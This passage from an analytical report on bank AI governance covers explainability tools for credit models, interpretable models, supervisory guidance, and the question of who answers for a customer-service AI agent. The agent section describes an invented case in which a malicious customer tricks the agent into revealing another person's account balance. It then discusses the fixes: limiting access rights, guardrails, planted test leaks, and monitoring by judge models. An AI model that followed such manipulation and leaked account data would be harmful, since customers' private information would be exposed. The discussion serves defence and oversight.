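On fair lending, the tools were better at identifying the sources of disparities than at helping to reduce them. At a 20% risk cut-off, the XGBoost models approved about 56% of Black and Hispanic applicants and 78% of non-Hispanic white applicants. (The researchers inferred race and ethnicity from names and addresses.) The ratio of these rates is about 0.72, below the 0.8 benchmark that many lenders use. When the researchers reweighted the data so that both groups had the same distribution of one input that a tool had identified as a source of the disparity, the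 ratio for XGBoost rose by an average of 12 points, compared with 4 for a random input.

Deleting the inputs the tools flagged mostly made the XGBoost model less accurate without making it much fairer, probably because other inputs carried similar information. Automated searches for alternative models worked better. The fairest models from three such methods raised minority approval rates by 10, 11 and 20 percentage points, but they also approved more people who later defaulted. Some of these methods use data on race during training, which lenders fear could count as intentional discrimination. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the CFPB told Congress in spring 2026 that it was concentrating on direct evidence of intent, which may well have increased that fear.

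To test the tools for model risk management, the researchers gave the companies data from a later period and asked what had changed the model's behaviour. Some tools could explain a significant part of the change. Methods that examined the new data, including the population stability index from the previous section, explained it no better than the original list of the model's most important inputs. A bank that can investigate only a few drift alerts should probably start with the inputs its model relies on most.

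### The case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions and instead use models that are interpretable from the start, such as a short table of points. An explanation that matched the black box in every case would be the model itself, so a simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. Rudin also disputes that interpretable models are usually less accurate on data with meaningful inputs, such as most credit files. Sudjianto, formerly of Wells Fargo, made the case for such models in lending alongside Scott Zoldi of the scoring company FICO on FinRegLab's podcast *Agus Sudjianto/Scott Zoldi*.

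Rudin's logical point applies most directly to LIME, which substitutes a simple model for the complex one. Shapley values add up exactly to the prediction they explain, but they lose information. For example, a second lender's model might give 26% for high debt alone, 18% for a short history alone and 34% for both. It would produce the same attribution as the first lender's model, 16 points for debt and 8 for the short history, but would penalize someone whose only problem is debt more heavily than the first model does.

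The tools also give different reasons for the same decision. For the complex models, two raw SHAP tools applied to the same applicant had an average of only 1.8 of the four reasons in common, and two LIME tools had 0.3. Changing the model affects the reasons even more. When the same raw SHAP tool was applied to the XGBoost model and the large neural network, only 30% of its reasons matched, although the two models were almost equally accurate.

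In partial defence of the tools, Blattner and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement disappears once related inputs are grouped, because many inputs measure nearly the same thing and two tools can name different inputs for the same problem. Their own figures suggest a smaller effect. Sorting the inputs into 14 categories, such as loan balance or severe delinquency, raised agreement between raw SHAP tools only from 1.8 to about 2.3. With four categories it reached 3.1, but even the LIME tools then agreed on 2.4, which suggests that broad categories make agreement easy.

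Their better argument is that using a simple model does not end the disagreement either. Raw SHAP tools agreed on only 2.4 of four reasons for the logistic regression, even though its coefficients can be read directly. A lender with a transparent model still has to choose a baseline and decide which four reasons to report.

Defenders of complex models can also point to accuracy. The usual measure, AUC, is the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. XGBoost scored 0.871 and the logistic regression 0.820. The complex models also generally had smaller racial disparities. A lender that gave up that accuracy for clearer explanations would refuse more people who would have repaid.

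But the study also contains some evidence for Rudin's side. One company used a method designed for transparency and built its model from only 20 inputs. The results don't identify which score belongs to which company, but the lowest of the six company scores was 0.844. Even if that was this model's score, it closed nearly half of the gap between the logistic regression and XGBoost. The result is only suggestive, because the researchers did not set out to compare interpretable models with complex ones and spent little time refining their logistic regression. Still, a lender that wants to use 652 inputs ought to test first how well a 20-input model performs.

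## Who answers for a bank's AI agent

Fiddler's August 2026 article *Governance Is What Lets Enterprises Move Faster on AI* opens with a case in which a bank gives its customers an AI agent that answers questions about their accounts, and a malicious customer tricks it into doing something the bank never intended. The bank then has to work out who is to blame. The article lists five candidates: the customer, the business unit that put the agent in front of the public, the agent's supplier, the developer of the underlying model, and the tools the agent called.

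The case comes from Fiddler's *Governing AI That Keeps Evolving With Maryam Ashoori*, a podcast in which Gade interviewed Ashoori, the head of product and engineering for IBM's AI governance software. The case and the article's main ideas are Ashoori's, while Gade mostly asked questions. Both sell the kind of software they were discussing.

As an invented example, suppose the customer tried to get another person's balance and the agent disclosed it. The business unit had decided the agent was ready, and the supplier had built it with access to every account. The model followed instructions it should have refused, and the lookup tool returned the balance without checking who was asking. Any of the five could have prevented the leak, so even if the bank reconstructed events perfectly, it would still not be obvious who was to blame.

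Ashoori said that, for the near future, whoever uses or applies an agent is responsible for it, because the agent inherits that person's access rights. This works for an employee who sends an agent to book a trip, but it fits the bank badly because the person using the service agent was the attacker. The article changes her rule and makes whoever "deploys" the agent responsible, which points to the business unit and makes more sense. Gade raised a harder case, in which an agent he built and gave to someone else goes wrong when that person runs it. Ashoori agreed that this was a problem but didn't solve it.

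Her remark about access rights is more useful as design advice. If the service agent had only the customer's rights, the lookup would have failed no matter how clever the trick was.

Ashoori says lawyers, regulators and business owners disagree about how to divide liability among the five. The bank's own duties are less uncertain, because AI doesn't change its underlying legal obligations, as Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes. The bank will therefore probably have to deal with the harmed customer first and then pursue its suppliers. Ashoori thinks regulation must catch up before anything can be enforced against suppliers. A bank can already negotiate audit rights and compensation in its contracts, although a small bank may have little leverage over a large model developer.

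### Visibility, control and accountability

Ashoori bases trust in AI on visibility, control and accountability, in that order. Visibility comes first because a bank can't assess the risk of a system it doesn't know about, and staff now build AI tools faster than their employers can catalogue them. Control means knowing the risks and having working limits on them. She says control without accountability is "just good intention".

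She uses "accountability" in two senses, though. When she introduces the three layers, she means that the company enforces its controls and can get information back to show that they work. In the bank case, she means that somebody has to answer for the damage. Software can help a good deal with enforcing and checking controls, but only the bank's management can decide who that somebody is. Gade recalled that at the social media companies where he had worked, the person who made a change was responsible if it took the site down. He also said a bank customer had asked him whether companies would manage agents like employees, and whether Fiddler sold to heads of human resources. He replied that it did not yet. Although an agent can have an identity and permissions like an employee's, nobody can discipline it.

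Control is a four-part loop in which the company defines a control, implements it, enforces it wherever the system runs, and tracks whether it worked and how it affected the business. Controls can come from company policy, the risks of the AI system, regulation or running costs, so an agent that uses too much computing time needs a limit just as one that leaks data does. Fiddler calls software that supports this loop a control plane. Ashoori was less attached to the term and called it just a tool.

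Fiddler's January 2026 announcement of a $30 million funding round, which Gade co-wrote, treats control as an engineering problem. One request to an agent can set off many calls to models and tools, and any of them can fail or return a plausible but wrong answer. The announcement calls for four kinds of control: reconstructing what happened, applying policy before the agent acts, evaluating behaviour reliably, and limiting cost. It makes the same point as Ashoori, that recording an agent's behaviour doesn't control it.

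It offers much less on who answers for the agent. Gade and his co-author write that regulators need the AI *system* to be accountable, but never assign duties to people. The August article assigns them by adopting Ashoori's version of the three lines of defence. That version also gives a role to internal auditors, who had none in Gade's 2022 proposal.

### One control, from policy to audit record

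Ashoori links each AI system to a use case, the use case to its risks, each risk to a control, and each control to a metric. She then links the metric to a business objective, a step she thinks most people forget. For the service agent, a rule that keeps other people's account data out of replies could look like this (the entries are invented):

| Link | Entry | What an auditor could ask to see |
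|---|---|---|
| AI system | The agent, its model and its account-lookup tool | Inventory entry with versions, suppliers and owner |
| Use case | Answering customers' questions about their own accounts | The approval and any limits attached to it |
| Risk | A reply reveals someone else's account data | The risk assessment and who wrote it |
| Control | Software checks each reply and blocks such data | The rule, its version and every change to it |
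| Metric | Share of planted test leaks that the software catches | Test results, the alert threshold and what staff did about alerts |
| Business objective | Questions answered without a member of staff | The trend, including harmless replies blocked by mistake |

The auditor would also need a record of the individual conversation. According to the January announcement, a control plane records what information an agent gathered, which policies applied, any exceptions, and why the software allowed an action. For the leaked balance, the useful details would be the customer's verified identity, the account the agent looked up, the draft reply, the result of the check, and the reply that went out. Such a log contains account data, so the bank has to protect it as carefully as the accounts.

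Choosing the metric is harder than the chain makes it look. Suppose the agent drafts a million replies a month, and 400 of them contain someone else's data. The software catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 0.2% of the harmless ones. The dashboard will show about 2,380 blocked replies, but only 380 of them were real leaks. It won't show the 20 leaks that got through. If the number of blocks halves next month, the bank can't tell from that figure whether the agent has improved or the software is missing more leaks.

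Checking a sample of sent replies doesn't help much, because leaks are so rare. Staff who read 5,000 random replies will probably find no leaks, and finding none would still be consistent with about 600 leaks a month at 95% confidence. Planting leaks works better. With a thousand planted leaks, testers could measure the catch rate to within about 1.4 percentage points, but only for the kinds of leak they thought of, and an attacker will look for others.

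A simpler metric is the number of times the agent looks up an account that the logged-in customer has no right to see. The bank can count these lookups from its logs, and an ordinary permission rule should keep the number at zero. Ashoori recommends evaluating an agent before launch, over time in production, and at every step within a run. Evaluating every step matters most here, because a check on the lookup stops the agent before it has anything to leak.

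The three lines of defence then divide up the work much as they do for a credit score. Risk and compliance staff define the controls. They and the auditors can see every AI system in the bank, while each business unit manages its own. Under this scheme, the head of the unit that launched the service agent answers within the bank for the leak, even if an outside supplier built the entire agent. Neither the article nor the podcast offers a clearer answer to the opening case.

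Some of Ashoori's other suggestions make it less clear who is accountable. She wants governance to start when a builder first describes an idea. Software would compare the idea with approved use cases and, if it found a close match, list the guardrails to add and let the work go ahead. She said IBM's version had brought about 55% "efficiency" in one quarter, but didn't explain the measure. She also told a listener that builders need only implement the guardrails, because someone else has done the risk analysis. If a guardrail turns out to be the wrong one, the business owner can blame the risk team, which can blame the matching software.

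Matching can also miss the most important difference between two agents. An agent that explains how to make a payment and one that makes the payment might have nearly identical descriptions. Before a bank relies on this shortcut, someone on its risk team should decide which differences always require human review, starting with permission to move money.

### What supervisors expect

The April 2026 guidance on model risk doesn't cover the service agent. In a footnote to SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies exclude generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". They don't argue that the principles of model risk management would fail for them, though some of the methods would be hard to apply. The guidance is about quantitative estimates, which a bank can often compare with later outcomes, but a reply to a customer usually has no such outcome.

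The footnote also says that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should determine the controls for any tool the guidance leaves out, so those tools aren't exempt from risk management. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reads this to mean that agents remain subject to the expectations that apply to banks in general.

In April the OCC wrote that the agencies would "in the near future" ask the public for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. On 9 July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned, and there was no sign of it by 5 December.

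Meanwhile, the OCC acted alone to fill part of the gap. On 4 November 2026 it issued a framework (OCC, 2026) for examiners who review banks' use of "super intelligence", its term for AI since an executive order. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. It suggests that banks could classify risk by what might go wrong and how much authority they have given the system, with less weight on how sophisticated the technology is. A simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may therefore be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Morrison Foerster's summary lists accountable executives, an owner for each use case and a complete inventory among the things a bank may have.

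Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework creates no enforceable standards and that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. A national bank can now largely anticipate what an examiner might ask about its service agent, but it doesn't know which answers are good enough.

Examiners were asking such questions before November. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) relayed a Reuters report in June that AI had become part of routine examinations. Tolomia (2026), in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus*, lists governance, vendor risk and kill switches among the subjects examined. A kill switch is only useful if the bank can operate without the agent. Ashoori suggests testing this by asking what would happen to the business if the model supplier's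 service went down for two minutes.

State regulators supervise about 79% of American banks. Their umbrella group published its own questions, documents and risk tiers for AI examinations in September, according to Pape (2026) in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. The federal agencies are also revising their guidance on outside suppliers, which matters for three of the five candidates in the bank case. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026) announced in November that the public would have more time to comment on the proposal.

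Supervisors in Canada and Singapore include more kinds of AI. The Canadian regulator OSFI counts AI and machine learning methods as models in its Guideline E-23, which takes effect in May 2027 and applies to insurers as well as banks. The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed AI risk guidelines in November 2025 that explicitly cover generative AI and agents. A bank that runs the same service agent in New York and Toronto may therefore need to treat it as a model only in Toronto.

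### Does Fiddler's product produce evidence for SR 26-2?

Fiddler advertises its agent product to financial firms as a source of audit evidence for SR 26-2 across predictive, generative and agentic systems. This is misleading for the service agent, because SR 26-2 doesn't apply to it. Fiddler also wrongly calls the guidance a "mandate" for continuous monitoring.

Fiddler has a better case when a generative system supplies a conventional model with data. Suppose an agent reads applicants' payslips and passes their income to the loan score from the earlier sections. The people who validate the score should examine the quality of its inputs, including that income figure, and records of how the agent extracted it would help them. Fiddler goes further, telling customers that such a link brings "the entire data lineage under examination". The guidance supports checking the input and considering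 how models depend on each other, but it doesn't bring the agent itself into scope.

A guardrail could well meet the guidance's definition of a model if it is a non-generative classifier that estimates the probability that a reply contains account data. The bank would then have federal guidance on validating the guardrail but none on validating the agent it checks.

The same records could still help with an OCC examination under the November framework, or with a customer's complaint. Fiddler would have a stronger case if it sold them for those purposes.

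### Traces, judges and dashboards

A trace is a step-by-step record of what an agent did. It doesn't establish whether the agent's behaviour was acceptable or who is liable, and neither Gade nor Ashoori claims it does. Ashoori points out that a trace comes too late if the agent has already leaked information, and Gade told her that a trace isn't very meaningful unless someone can evaluate it. The best argument for tracing is that every later judgement depends on it. If the record includes the policy in force at the time, an auditor can at least tell whether the agent broke the bank's own rules, and a bank that wants compensation from a supplier needs evidence of where the failure began. But the trace may stop at the supplier's interface, so the bank can often see only what it sent to an outside model and what came back.

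Many companies use another AI model to judge an agent's work, since people can't read a million replies. The judge then needs validation too. The January announcement says that such judges can be biased and inconsistent, and that their verdicts can change with the wording of the prompt. It recommends calibrating them and monitoring them for drift. This is reasonable if staff label a set of replies themselves and measure how often the judge's verdicts match theirs, as they would for any other classifier. It works less well where the staff disagree with each other. Gade said on the podcast that "many times you don't know what good looks like", which is as much a problem for the judge as for the agent. A bank can avoid some of the difficulty by using judges only for questions that need them, such as whether a reply was misleading. Ordinary software can check facts, such as whether the agent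 opened the wrong account.

Independence is the harder problem for a company that sells dashboards. Gade asked Ashoori whether a control plane should be independent of the companies that build AI, and she said it was best practice for someone other than the builder to do the checking. Fiddler can fairly claim to meet this test when another company built the agent. But if Fiddler supplies both the guardrail and the figures on how well it works, it is assessing its own product. Effective challenge also depends on influence inside the bank, which no supplier can provide. A bank can deal with most of these problems by giving its validators the raw logs, letting them plant their own test leaks, and giving someone outside the business unit the power to switch the agent off.

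### The survey and loss figures

To support its case for urgency, Fiddler's August article says that roughly 78% of business executives are not strongly confident they could pass an independent AI governance audit within 90 days, and that a $20 billion enterprise with weak governance loses about $70 million a year.

Fiddler's article credits the first figure to a survey published in April 2026 by Grant Thornton, an accounting and consulting firm that sells advice on AI. On the podcast, Ashoori gave the figure as 75% without citing a source and described the executives as "not confident". That is a stronger claim than saying they lack strong confidence, which is also true of someone who is fairly confident of passing. The survey measures how executives feel about an audit, and the article gives no separate result for banks or insurers.

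The article cites Fiddler's own podcast for the $70 million figure, but Ashoori gave no source for it there. She also didn't explain what counts as weak governance, or whether the $20 billion is the company's annual revenue or its value. If it is revenue, the loss comes to 0.35% of it, which isn't absurd but can't be verified. A bank shouldn't use the $70 million figure to justify a purchase.

The article also reports that accountability keeps ranking as the main obstacle to adopting agents, "above cost and above performance". Ashoori's evidence came from asking an IBM customer advisory board. Customers who advise a seller of governance software are likely to care about governance more than most. On the podcast, she also didn't compare accountability with cost or performance.

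There is little independent evidence from 2026. A report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT, cited by American Banker, found that American lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, and that standard insurance policies leave significant gaps. But few companies used generative AI in 2021, and the figure isn't specific to banks. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cites six unnamed people who say banking regulators are stepping up efforts to contain AI risks. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general want Congress to act as well. These articles are good evidence that officials are worried. A buyer would find it far more useful to have figures on how often banks' and insurers' agents fail, or on whether firms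 with a control plane have fewer failures, but neither Fiddler nor Ashoori offers any.
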